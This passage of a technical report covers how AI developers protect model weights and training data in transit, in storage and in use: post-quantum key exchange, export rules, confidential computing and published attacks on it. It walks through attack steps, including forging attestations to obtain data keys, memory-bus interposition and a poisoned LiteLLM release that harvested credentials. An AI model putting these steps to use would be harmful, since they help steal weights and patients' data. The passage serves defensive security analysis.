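If the rest of the system works, an attacker has to break both X25519 and ML-KEM. A predictable random number generator can undermine both at once. The server's random value for ML-KEM comes straight from its generator, and the client recovers that value exactly. A malicious client therefore gets 32 bytes of raw output, which is more than the attack on Dual EC needs. The attacker could then predict the X25519 keys and ML-KEM values in the server's later connections with other clients. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn of this and cite the 2014 experiments with Dual EC.

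They also caution against copying the design into other protocols, because their security argument depends on how TLS 1.3 mixes the record of all earlier messages into its keys. A private network that only joined two secrets together might not be as safe.

Servers that still run TLS 1.2 can't use the hybrids. According to iTnews, the NSA advises upgrading them where possible, and otherwise using its older approved algorithms and recording each server in a plan for managing the risk. The agency also tells operators to remove the weaker curves from their settings and not to leave old options switched on afterwards. Otherwise, two servers that support the hybrid may still end up using a curve alone, as happened with one of the OpenSSL flaws from early 2026.

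For a transfer between two known companies, such as an AI developer and its cloud provider, the safest setting is to refuse any connection that is not hybrid. This setting would shut out some visitors to a public website, but the two companies don't have that problem.

### Impersonation needs a live connection

The hybrids protect the key agreement but not the certificate, so a connection can use ML-KEM and still rely on a P-256 signature to establish who is at the other end.

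Suppose an attacker learns to forge such signatures in 2028 and can intercept traffic between the developer and the provider. The attacker presents a forged certificate to the developer, completes a normal hybrid key exchange, and receives the weights. The attacker then opens a second connection to the real provider and passes the files on, so that both companies see a successful encrypted transfer.

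As with forged software updates, an attacker who can forge signatures can't use them against past transfers, because a forged signature doesn't reveal the one-time keys of the connection recorded in 2026. Broken signatures expose transfers only from the day of the first forgery, and the attacker has to intercept the connection during the transfer. An attacker who can break the key agreement needs only a recording of the connection to decrypt the transfer, even years later.

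This is a good reason to upgrade key agreement before signatures, although Valsorda thinks signatures are now urgent too. The signature upgrade is also harder to complete. A server is safe from forgery only when it has stopped trusting every certificate authority with a vulnerable key, because the attacker can choose which authority to impersonate. Two companies can avoid much of this work by setting up their own small certificate authority for transfers between them, having it sign with ML-DSA, and configuring their servers to trust only that authority.

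### Further ways to protect a transfer

A developer can add other protections to TLS or, in the case of a courier, do without a network connection.

| Protection | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the files before sending them | Breaking the connection yields only ciphertext | The file keys travel by a route the attacker can't read |
| A key shared in advance | Breaking the key agreement is not enough | Both companies keep the shared key secret |
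| A private link | Fewer people can make a recording | The line's operator, and everyone with access to the route, can be trusted |
| Carrying disks | There is no network traffic to record | The couriers, and the machines that write and read the disks, can be trusted |

Encrypting the files before transfer is often easy because the developer can send the ciphertext it already stores, but it still has to send the data keys securely. If it sends them over another X25519 connection, an attacker who recorded both connections must compute two private keys instead of one. Sending the data keys over a hybrid connection, or wrapping them under a key delivered in person, adds much more protection.

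TLS 1.3 supports keys shared in advance and offers two modes for using them. In the more secure mode, the servers combine the shared key with a fresh key agreement, so an attacker must both steal the key and break the key agreement. The other mode omits the key agreement, so anyone who later steals the shared key can read every recorded connection that used it in this mode. In the basic protocol, a shared key also replaces the certificate, though an extension lets servers use both.

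Shared keys do not depend on public-key mathematics, which makes them attractive if a state might know an unpublished attack on it. They are awkward to manage in large numbers, since ten companies that all exchange files with one another need 45 keys, one for each pair. A developer with two or three cloud providers could manage them easily.

A private link makes it harder for criminals to record traffic, but it is not a substitute for encryption, and an intelligence service may be able to get the line's operator to cooperate. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on the Snowden documents, that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the private lines between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Much of that traffic was unencrypted because the companies regarded the lines as their own. Google had already sped up its work on encrypting its lines that June.

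A courier who takes five hours to deliver disks holding 2 TB matches a line of about 0.9 gigabits a second. The risks are theft and secret copying on the way. The developer can deal with both by encrypting the disks with AES-256 and sending the key separately after the recipient confirms that they arrived. Couriers are impractical for updates every few days or for dozens of data centres, so they suit rare deliveries to isolated places such as Los Alamos.

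All of these methods leave a copy of the weights at the other company. Encrypting the transfer does not protect that copy if the company's staff leak the files or an intruder takes them from its servers. The Meta and Mistral leaks also began with legitimate recipients. The developer can limit how many companies receive the weights and keep control of the data keys. It can also contractually require recipients to use the same access controls it uses itself, but it cannot easily check whether they do.

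### What US export law accepts

If an American developer sends files to a data centre abroad, it may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, makes an exception for encrypted transfers. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of 17 August 2026, sending, carrying or storing technology or software does not count as an export if:

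- it is unclassified;
- it has end-to-end encryption;
- the encryption uses modules that comply with FIPS 140-2 or its successors and follows current NIST guidance, or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

End-to-end encryption here means the data is never readable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Each side's own secure network within its country counts as part of that side, so TLS between the two networks can qualify. The sender and recipient can also be the same company, so a developer could keep an encrypted backup in Germany and the key in the United States without exporting anything.

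The exception covers the encrypted files but not the key. If the developer would need a licence to send the files unencrypted, it needs a comparable one to hand over a key or password that it knows will release them. Loading a model in a foreign data centre requires having the data keys there, so a developer that would need a licence to run the model abroad still needs one if the weights are sent encrypted.

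Whether a company needs a licence for weights has changed twice in two years. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. That May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the congressional watchdog GAO confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it stayed legally in effect. A new rule removed the weights control on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule concentrates on advanced chips and on data centres that rent them to Chinese companies.

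Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also reports the removal, and does not list the encryption exception among the provisions that changed. The exception presumably still applies, but fewer transfers need it. Without a specific control on weights, a developer probably needs no licence to send ordinary commercial weights to most countries. It might still need one for an embargoed destination or a blacklisted recipient, or if the weights contained controlled technical knowledge, such as how to make advanced chips.

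The regulations are also less clear now about how to classify weights, because the entry that listed them as technology was deleted. Information that is neither technology, as the regulations define it, nor software is not subject to them, so a lawyer could now argue either that weights are covered or that they are not.

The State Department has a similar exception for military information, which also excludes Russia and could matter for a model trained on weapons data. According to the text that JD Supra reproduces, a company that doesn't use modules complying with the federal standard must provide security at least comparable to the 128 bits of AES-128. If the new attacks have reduced X25519's security below 128 bits, a transfer that depends on it alone might no longer meet that requirement.

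Both exceptions treat ciphertext as useless to anyone who copies it, and BIS explicitly does not count access to properly encrypted files as a release. This is reasonable if the encryption lasts, but a foreign intelligence service could record a transfer in 2026 that was protected by P-256 and met every condition. If the service decrypted the recording in 2031, it would have the weights even though, under the law, the developer had never exported them.

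## Decrypting weights to run the model

A company that receives encrypted weights must decrypt them to run the model, because an accelerator cannot compute on AES ciphertext. Once they are decrypted, the secrecy of the weights depends on who can read the machines' memory.

### Where the plain copies are

When a serving machine loads a model, its processor decrypts the checkpoint in host memory (the machine's ordinary memory) and sends the weights to the accelerators over a PCIe connection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA B200 accelerator has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 2 TB example model needs at least 11 of them. The copy in host memory may last only minutes, but the copy in accelerator memory stays until the developer replaces the model. While the model runs, the accelerators mostly send each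 other intermediate results. During training, they also exchange weight updates.

Thieves can target the decrypted weights without tampering with the developer's software. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes two published attacks. In Hermes, someone attaches a recording device to the PCIe connection and reconstructs a neural network exactly from the traffic. In TunnelS, an attacker on another host machine uses a modified driver to read an accelerator's memory through PCIe capacity the model isn't using. The model keeps running normally in both cases.

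### From measurement to key

Confidential computing is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the weights. Current systems combine a processor that isolates and encrypts a virtual machine's memory, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, with an accelerator from NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell generation. A developer can make the release of the data keys depend on this protection:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in memory encrypted with a key that the cloud provider's software never receives. It also computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, called a measurement.
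2. The accelerator starts with firmware signed by NVIDIA and produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings. The virtual machine checks the report and agrees on encryption keys with the accelerator.
3. The virtual machine creates a fresh key pair. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, a fingerprint of the new public key and a random number that the key service has just sent. This signed statement is an attestation.
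4. The key service checks the attestation and the accelerator's report, and compares the measurement with its list of approved software. The random number shows that nobody is reusing an old attestation.
5. If everything matches, the key service has the HSM unwrap the data keys and encrypts them to the virtual machine's public key.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the PCIe connection. The accelerator decrypts them into a protected part of its memory.

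The developer can leave some of the checking to the manufacturers. Intel offers a service that verifies the processor's attestation and forwards the accelerator's evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this arrangement separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The developer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff with the weights, but it does have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. It also has to trust its own program, because a measurement only identifies the software. The key service will release the keys to an approved program even if that program has a serious flaw.

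Attestation does not reveal where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Unless the developer checks the location some other way, they cannot tell a server in a guarded data centre from an identical one in an attacker's laboratory.

### What the hardware leaves unencrypted

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, examined how confidential computing works on NVIDIA's H100. The processor encrypts host memory, but the accelerator keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory. Access controls block the host from reading a protected region that can cover about 90 per cent of the accelerator's memory. This memory sits in the same sealed package as the computing cores. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside, because NVIDIA considers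 such attacks highly impractical.

| Place | When weights are there | Protection with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | During loading | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe connection | During loading | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | As long as the model runs | Access controls, no encryption |
| Links between accelerators | Mainly during training | Encrypted on Blackwell |
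| Network between racks | During transfers and some training | None, so the developer has to add its own |

Jain and colleagues write that one unprotected machine is enough to break the isolation of a whole group working on the same model. Outsiders also struggle to check NVIDIA's claims. Gu and colleagues could experiment with the driver's kernel module, the only open source component, but had to infer much of the rest from patents and presentations.

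### The developers' plans

In May 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators with their own cryptographic identities, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached particular chips. A year later Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a design paper on confidential inference. In that design, a key service releases the model's keys only after checking an attestation. Anthropic also runs its models on Google and Amazon chips, which NVIDIA's protections don't cover.

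Adoption of confidential computing lags behind these plans. Jain and colleagues write that most models still run without it. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked it fourth in importance.

### What it costs

Slow performance used to be a good reason to avoid confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 10 to 20 per cent extra delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found much less slowdown on a machine with an Intel processor and eight B200 accelerators. They ran each test with and without the protection on the same hardware.

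| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one accelerator, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four accelerators, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight accelerators, adapted software | About 3% |
| The same, but with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Running a model on one accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

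Most of the slowdown with standard software comes from communication between the processor and the accelerator. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In one test, the processor sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, and output fell by a third. A program can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, confidential computing made a step 2.4 times slower when the processor sent commands separately and 4 per cent slower when it replayed a recorded sequence.

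Encryption adds more overhead to training because the accelerators exchange much more data, and it reduces the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18 per cent. Loading is also slower, though this hardly matters for a model that runs for weeks. Depending on the test, weights reached an accelerator at 3.5 to 10 GB a second instead of about 52, so 100 GB would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of two.

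Confidential.ai has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, and the tests cover one machine with carefully adapted software. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection works. Still, the results suggest that performance is no longer a strong objection for a developer that can spare engineers for the work.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken parts of this protection. Three physical attacks appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), and a software attack followed in April 2026.

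| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to servers with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data on Intel machines, and a valid AMD attestation for a tampered virtual machine |
| WireTap | Physical access to older Intel servers, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | An attestation key for SGX, Intel's older isolation system |
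| TEE.fail | Physical access to servers with current DDR5 memory, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| TDXRay | Control of the cloud provider's software | None | Sensitive data inferred from Intel virtual machines |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) has the most serious consequences for model weights. The researchers placed a small device between a memory module and the motherboard to record the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts, although an earlier group had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000. The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. To protect up to a terabyte without slowing down, Intel uses a method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs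 at an address without decrypting it.

The researchers recognised repeated values while an Intel processor was signing and used them to recover the key that certifies the machine's attestations. They could then sign an attestation for any software running on a machine with no protection. The process took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

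The accelerator's report did not stop Chuang and colleagues from running a language model application outside the protected environment. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. If a developer's key service had accepted the same evidence, it would have sent the data keys to a machine whose operator could read everything.

The manufacturers do not consider this a defect. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeated that the technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Until developers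 replace these processors, they will have to rely on guards and locked racks.

The TDXRay attack requires no physical access. A malicious cloud provider watches how a virtual machine uses shared parts of the processor and infers data from the pattern of its memory accesses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises programmers to follow Intel's guidance on side channels, which means writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. The attack probably threatens keys and customers' prompts more than weights, because a program reads the weights in much the same order whatever their values are.

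Weights have leaked in laboratory tests too. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing changes in encrypted memory.

### What a state can do that a remote thief cannot

A remote thief usually needs a software flaw, which the developer can fix with an update once someone finds it. A state may be able to put a person in the data centre or order the operator to let one in. It could also alter memory modules before delivery, and a software update would not remove a recording device from a memory slot.

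Large cloud providers protect their buildings and supply chains well. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) accepts that this makes an attack like TEE.fail considerably harder, but asks whether governments could compel the providers to cooperate. The British notice to Apple suggests that a provider under such an order might be forbidden to warn its customer.

A state with influence over a chip maker could have it sign malicious firmware or certify a false attestation key, without needing to enter the data centre. The developer could not detect this through attestation, because the same manufacturer vouches for the result.

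An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the developer's own machines. A state can buy a server, extract its attestation key in a laboratory and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. It would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. A frontier developer knows which machines it rents, so a list is practical. An attacker would then need the key from a listed processor, which is much harder to get than the key from a server it bought.

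### Scattering the weights with CloakLM

The accelerator keeps weights unencrypted, so Jain and colleagues tried to make a stolen copy of its memory hard to use. Ordinary software stores weights in long continuous stretches, in the order of the model's layers, so a thief who copies the memory can find where each layer begins and reassemble the model.

The CloakLM software breaks up this arrangement by loading the layers in random order and scattering each table of weights over separate 2 MB pages of memory. It also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down copying of the memory. The model's own program uses an address table to find the pages, so the model's answers don't change.

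The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they needed about eight hours to rebuild 11 GB of a model from a memory copy, even though the attacker had the architecture and a correct answer for comparison. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time, because its 32 pages can be in about 10³⁵ different orders. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

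The models ran no slower, but loading took about 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. If the delay kept growing at that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

The protection is weaker than encryption because a thief still obtains every weight in readable form. The memory experiment tested only a search through whole arrangements of the pages. A more sophisticated attacker might look for pages that fit together, or compare the pages with the public weights of a related model. The test of the recording attack was also limited, because Jain and colleagues simulated the device in software and used a small image classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent when they rebuilt it from the scrambled traffic.

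CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host. Anyone who controls the operating system or the software beneath the virtual machine can read the address table and put the pages back in order, so CloakLM does little against a dishonest cloud provider. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder and recommend adding it to confidential computing. It would be most useful against someone who can copy an accelerator's memory but can't access the host.

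### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would avoid unencrypted copies, because it lets a machine calculate with numbers it cannot read. A toy version keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 23. The owner hides 5 by adding a secret 11, which gives 16, and hides 7 by adding a secret 20, which gives 27 and so a remainder of 4. The machine adds 16 and 4 to get 20. The owner subtracts both secrets, 31 in total, to get −11, then adds 23 to get 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

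A neural network also needs multiplication. Practical schemes support it by hiding numbers behind small errors, as in lattice cryptography, but every multiplication makes the errors larger. The machine has to refresh the ciphertext with a long calculation before the errors make the result unrecoverable.

Computing on encrypted data has sped up quickly but is still far too slow. In December 2025, researchers reported that their system Cerium took 134 seconds for one encrypted run of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using several accelerators. A single accelerator does the same run on unencrypted data in a fraction of a second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take more than four and a half hours. These systems usually encrypt only the customer's input and leave the weights readable, and encrypting the weights too would take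 even longer.

Computing on encrypted weights has other obstacles besides speed. If the developer encrypted the weights under its own key, the model's answers would be encrypted too, and the developer would have to decrypt each one before a customer could read it. The usual schemes also rely on structured lattices, and Anthropic's 2026 results reduced confidence in them.

### How a forged attestation would obtain the key

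TEE.fail forged attestations with a stolen key. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could forge them without physical access to any hardware. The manufacturers all sign attestations with ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature method, but they use different curves.

| Manufacturer | Signature on the attestation | Signature on the manufacturer's root certificate |
|---|---|---|
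| Intel (TDX) | ECDSA on P-256 | ECDSA on P-256 |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | ECDSA on P-384 | RSA with a 4,096-bit key |
| NVIDIA | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |

Intel's attestations therefore depend on the curve that Google and Mozilla began to abandon in December 2026. Suppose a state can compute P-256 private keys and has already stolen an encrypted checkpoint:

1. Intel publishes its root certificate so that anyone can verify an attestation. The state takes the public key from it and computes the private key.
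2. With that key, it certifies a processor that does not exist.
3. It writes an attestation for this processor, using the measurement of the developer's approved software and a public key of its own. It may have seen the measurement in an earlier attestation.
4. The key service finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and the random number it has just sent. It encrypts the data keys to the state's public key.
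5. The state decrypts the data keys and then the checkpoint on an ordinary computer.

The state still needs a way to reach the key service, which might mean taking over a machine on the developer's network. If the service also requires a report from an accelerator, the state can try to forward a genuine one, as Chuang and colleagues did. NVIDIA's stronger curve prevents this only if the developer ties the report to the virtual machine that requested the keys.

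A list of approved processors gives less protection against an attacker who can break P-256 than against TEE.fail. An attestation comes with a certificate containing the processor's public key, so the attacker could compute a listed machine's private key after seeing one of its attestations. The developer also needs a check that does not depend on P-256, such as a login signed with ML-DSA or a secret installed on each machine in advance.

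Choosing AMD processors would help if the weakness is limited to curves of about 256 bits, but not against a large quantum computer. A sound curve also doesn't protect a chip that checks signatures incorrectly. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD processors used an unsuitable hash function to verify updates to microcode, the instructions built into the chip. This let someone with administrator access to the host load altered microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD corrected the check with an update.

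*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to load an encrypted model without attestation. During setup, the developer burns a symmetric key into write-once fuses on the chip, and only software in the protected environment can use it. The researchers' prototype encrypts a small image-recognition model under a key derived from the one in the fuses. It works without a network connection and slowed the model's answers by about 6 per cent. The machine never requests the key, so an attacker who could forge signatures would not learn it from any message. The approach suits devices that the developer prepares itself, such as cameras or robots. It would be harder to use in a rented data centre, where someone else installs the machines. The researchers also exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail from their threat model.

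Even when the attestation is genuine, the key service usually relies on public-key cryptography to protect the data keys it sends. If it uses X25519 alone, an attacker who records the exchange could decrypt it later with a large enough quantum computer, as with any other transfer protected this way. The developer writes the software at both ends, so it can switch to a hybrid of X25519 and a post-quantum algorithm without waiting for new processors.

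## Protecting training data

Model weights pass through a limited number of machines, which the developer can list. Training data comes from many suppliers, and programs and people read it constantly before any model trains on it. Whenever researchers change a filter, a program has to read the raw files again, and it usually writes another copy. RAND tells companies in its lifecycle guidance to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices. The same rule is hard to apply to training text that a freelance doctor has to read and correct on a laptop at home.

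Training data can also stay sensitive long after weights of the same age have lost their value. A note about a 30-year-old patient's psychiatric treatment could still harm the patient if it leaked fifty years later. Licensed books and news archives can keep their commercial value for decades, and a developer that leaks them may have to compensate the owners.

### From the hospital to the training run

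Suppose a hospital network licenses 400 GB of doctors' notes to an AI developer, which hires a labelling company to have experts check some of them. A person or program can read the notes at almost every stage.

| Stage | Where the notes are readable | Who can decrypt them |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The hospital's database, and the server that prepares the files | The hospital, and its cloud provider if that company runs the key service |
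| Transfer | Memory of the servers at both ends | Both servers, until the connection closes |
| Storage on arrival | Nowhere, until a program opens the files | Accounts with permission in the developer's key service |
| Cleaning | Memory of the machines that remove duplicates, names and damaged text | The cleaning programs' accounts |
| Labelling | Contractors' screens, and the labelling company's servers | The labelling company, under its own keys, and contractors with a login |
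| Preparation | Machines that split the text into tokens and mix it with other sources | The preparation programs' accounts |
| Training | Memory of the machines that feed the accelerators | The training program's account |

The token files are long lists of numbers that anyone with the developer's token list can turn back into text. By the time training begins, at least five copies of the data exist: the hospital's original, the developer's raw, cleaned and tokenised versions, and the labelling company's copy. The hospital controls the keys only to its original.

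Encrypting every copy would not stop a thief who controls the cleaning program, because that program has permission to decrypt every note. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief could use the program's account to download all 400 GB in just over five minutes. The developer can reduce this risk by disconnecting the cleaning machines from the internet, so that a compromised program cannot send the notes over it.

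A contractor's account needs much less access. If the labelling system shows one note at a time and limits each contractor to 200 a day, someone who steals a login can read at most 200 notes a day out of perhaps 100 million.

### The breaches at Mercor and Scale AI

Mercor, an American startup, pays experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In March 2026 an intruder got into its systems through software that thousands of other companies also used. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) describe the main steps:

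1. Attackers apparently used credentials from an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The credentials let them publish their own versions of LiteLLM, an open source library that connects programs to AI models.
2. On 24 March, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on the public site from which Python programmers install packages.
3. On each machine that installed one, hidden code searched for database passwords, cloud credentials and remote-login keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers.
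4. An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems until 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information.

Accounts of the loss differ. The law firm Hausfeld's page *Mercor Data Breach* cites a complaint that lists about 211 GB of candidate records, 3 TB of video and identity-verification data, and 939 GB of source code and internal data. The total, just over 4 TB, is about what the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed, so the figures may come from the thieves. According to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the data appears to include faces and voices, which, unlike passwords, people can't change.

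Mercor (2026) says the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million.

Mercor also describes the effect on its customers as very limited, because many have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Keeping the data off the supplier's servers protects it even if the supplier uses encryption poorly. Meta nevertheless suspended its work with Mercor over fears that the breach had exposed training methods, and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

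Mercor doesn't mention encryption in either of its statements. Ordinary storage encryption would have made no difference if the stolen credentials belonged to an account that could read the files. A separate key for identity documents, which only the identity-checking program could use, might have kept those documents secret. A simpler precaution, setting systems to install one exact version of LiteLLM, would have worked earlier. Companies that had done this were safe because their machines didn't automatically fetch the new version.

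In October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the project had accidentally published a master key in May. The project's staff removed the file but did not revoke the key, and an attacker later used it to take control of the project's code repositories. Users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of uploading the package, which gave victims little time to replace the credentials.

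Training data can leak without an intruder. In June 2025 Business Insider found that the labelling company Scale AI kept confidential material for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They found training data and at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. Google encrypts the documents it stores but decrypts them for anyone the owner allows, which in this case meant everyone with the link. A stranger with the link could also have changed some of the files.

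### What models memorise

File encryption does not stop a model from repeating its training data. Researchers can test for memorised text by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. If each of the hospital's 100 million notes were one sequence, that would be between 100,000 and 10 million notes. The estimates are averages for particular models and data sets, so they do not reliably predict the rate for any one collection.

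Memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A model is therefore less likely to reproduce a unique note than a widely copied paragraph, but researchers have extracted rare and sensitive passages too.

Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent people from extracting memorised training data from a model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of four commercial models on fourteen books. The researchers extracted text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). The sample was too small to rank the models, and such tests generally miss some of what a model has memorised.

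A developer can reduce leaks of training data by removing duplicates before training and blocking answers that match the training text. Thieves who have the weights can bypass the block and try to extract the data as many times as they like. Old weights may need protection even when they have no commercial value, because they could still contain private training data such as patients' notes.

Differential privacy limits how much a model memorises during training. The training program caps the influence of each example and adds random noise, so that leaving out any one example would hardly change the finished model. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, and found no detectable memorisation. However, Google reported that the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

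### Training without pooling the data

A hospital may be able to contribute to a model without giving the developer readable patient notes. One option is federated learning, in which sites share weights instead of data, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories did in a prototype. But the coordinator can compare the weights it sent out with the weights it gets back. In 2019, researchers at MIT showed that the changes in weights from a small amount of training can be enough to reconstruct the training examples.

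Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send the updates 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B share 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 2.

| Hospital | Update | Secret numbers | Message to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10, +7 | 20 |
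| B | 5 | −10, +2 | −3 |
| C | 4 | −7, −2 | −5 |

The coordinator adds the messages and gets 12, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel out. It can work out C's update only if both A and B reveal the numbers they share with C.

Secure multi-party computation also hides the data from the machines that train the model. Each hospital splits its numbers into random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by different companies. For example, if every sum is reduced to its remainder after division by 23, one hospital can split 9 into 14 and 18, and another can split 6 into 21 and 8. The first server adds 14 and 21 to get 12, and the second adds 18 and 8 to get 3. These results add up to 15, the sum of 9 and 6, but neither server's shares reveal either number.

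Multiplication takes much longer because the servers have to exchange messages. In a common two-server method, each server sends a disguised copy of its share of the weights at every training step. A trillion weights at 8 bytes each come to 8 TB, which takes almost two hours to send at 10 gigabits a second, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley reported using multi-party computation to train an image classifier in a little over a day, a job that takes well under an hour on readable data.

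The hospital could instead encrypt the notes and release the key only to isolated hardware that proves it is running an approved training program.

| Method | Whom the hospital has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The coordinator, unless secure aggregation hides the updates | Accelerators at every site, and repeated transfers of the weights |
| Secure multi-party computation | Enough of the companies running the servers not to combine their shares | Far too slow for frontier models |
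| Isolated hardware | The chip makers, the authors of the training program and the people who guard the building | Training 10–13% slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests |

Isolated hardware is the most practical choice for a frontier model. With federated learning, a hospital would need enough accelerators to train the whole model, and exchanging a 2 TB model would take about 54 minutes per round at 10 gigabits a second. Federated learning makes more sense for smaller models, or where the law forbids moving the data off site. None of these methods protects the data during labelling, because contractors have to read the notes. They also don't prevent the finished model from repeating what it has memorised.

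### When old transfers become readable

Suppose the hospital has sent the developer new notes every month since the start of 2020 over connections that rely on Curve25519 alone. A state has recorded all the encrypted traffic, and in 2031 it learns how to compute the private keys. If the hospital and the developer switched to a hybrid key exchange at the start of 2027, this attack exposes the 84 transfers made before the switch but not the later ones.

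Even the oldest notes could still harm the patients. The developer can train a new model or replace a stolen password, but it cannot get the recordings back or change a patient's medical history. If the state already knew of such an attack in 2020, it could have secretly read every delivery as it arrived.

The suppliers also have to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a 2027 target for post-quantum cryptography, with critical systems finishing earlier, but it covers only their own systems. A hospital or labelling company with older server software may still be unable to use a hybrid.

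Even a hybrid may not protect medical records for long enough. A note will stay secret until 2076 only if either the curve or ML-KEM resists every attack for fifty years. DES had been a standard for only about twenty years when a public project found one of its keys. For the most sensitive records, the hospital can avoid public-key methods by encrypting the files with AES-256 and delivering the key by hand.

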